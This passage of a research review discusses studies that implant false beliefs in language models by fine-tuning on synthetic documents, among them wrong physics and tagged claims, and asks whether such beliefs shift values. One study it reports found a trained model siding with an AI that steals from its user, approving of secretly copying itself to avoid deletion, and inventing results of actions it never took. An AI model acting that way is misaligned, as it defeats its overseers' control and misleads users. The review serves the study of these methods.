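Training on documents worked best overall. A model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F, instead of the usual 350 °F, used 450 in its recipes and in code for a smart oven. It also took the heat into account when estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. The false law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Most of the beliefs hardly weakened when the researchers told the trained models that somebody had just taught them something false and asked for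 their real opinion.

The blatantly false claims were the exception. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when shown a passage that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could pick the law out as false. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers could still tell most of the implanted claims from real knowledge, and failed only on the most plausible ones. So the model had kept the old physics alongside the new and used one or the other depending on the question, a little like the people in Wei Dai's account.

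Because teaching a model one claim at a time is slow, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in the tags, then tested it on claims it had not been trained on. An answer counted as a success if the model acted on the claim as its own knowledge and didn't mention where it had come from. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Their list included claims about physics, such as that light travels more slowly than sound.

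Again, the claims that most contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant, and the model yielded to argument more easily than models trained on a single claim. Both studies used models much less capable than the strongest of 2026. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they know more and notice contradictions better, but Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that training on documents works better in larger models.

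"Belief" in these studies means a way of behaving. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than definite beliefs that anyone can look up, and that the main difficulty is measuring these tendencies.

Even if the model had fully accepted the inverse cube law, this would not have caused an ontological crisis. The false law changes how strongly things attract each other but keeps masses, distances and planets. Under such a law the slightest disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or off into space, so a goal about planets would be much harder to achieve. But the goal would still be well defined, because none of these claims removes anything from the model's world as basic as the atoms that de Blanc's thermostat lost.

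### Did anyone check the values afterwards?

Neither study of false physics asked the model what was funny, painful or fair. Slocum and colleagues tested how far each claim spread through the model's factual reasoning, and noted that they had not covered beliefs about values.

Other researchers have implanted claims closer to ethics and then tested models' attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents presenting facts about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis shifted models' attitudes on direct questions about these subjects. The training did not shift their attitudes on loosely related questions or change their behaviour in later tasks. Training on conversations in which people expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect behaviour in later tasks.

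The most detailed check is a small project, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, which trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents reporting that a research consortium found in 2027 that the most advanced AI systems are moral persons. It then asked the original and trained models 50 questions about a story in which an AI steals from its user because it thinks it deserves payment. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained one did in 38 per cent of its answers. Putting the same information in the model's instructions had a larger effect.

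Another AI then interviewed the trained model in seven scenarios, up to five times each. In a conversation about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying itself to avoid deletion. This went beyond what it had learned, because the consortium's finding covered only eleven specific systems. In five workplace scenarios, which also set human interests against those of AIs, it behaved much as before. In the remaining scenario, it began to invent the results of actions it hadn't taken, which made the comparison useless.

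This result creates a difficulty for any future test with physics. Suppose researchers taught a model a new theory of matter and found that it judged jokes and pains just as before. The reply to Tegmark predicts this, but the model might also have failed to connect the new theory with jokes and pains, as Qwen failed to connect moral personhood with the workplace. A better test would give the model two goals and see what happened to each. One could concern a physical quantity that the new theory abolishes, and the other how people respond to something. The possible results would be:

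| Physical goal | Goal about responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | The responses work as an anchor |
| Survives | Survives | The model isn't using the new theory, or has found a good translation |
| Fails | Fails | The anchor doesn't work, or the training damaged the model |

Researchers would also need to know how much a model's judgements vary when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine leading models into three moral dilemmas. In one, a system monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to act before a manager gives permission. They wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same morally relevant facts in different words, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often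 a model acted by 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three dilemmas. A shift of 20 or 30 points after a lesson in physics would therefore be very weak evidence that the lesson had changed the model's judgement.

Better measurement wouldn't remove another problem. Language models learn from books by people who kept calling snow white and toothache painful while Newton, Maxwell and quantum mechanics changed physics. A model whose judgements stayed steady under a new theory might only be imitating these writers. To find out whether the concept itself kept the judgements steady, researchers would need cases that people have never faced and written about, and there are no human answers to compare for those cases.
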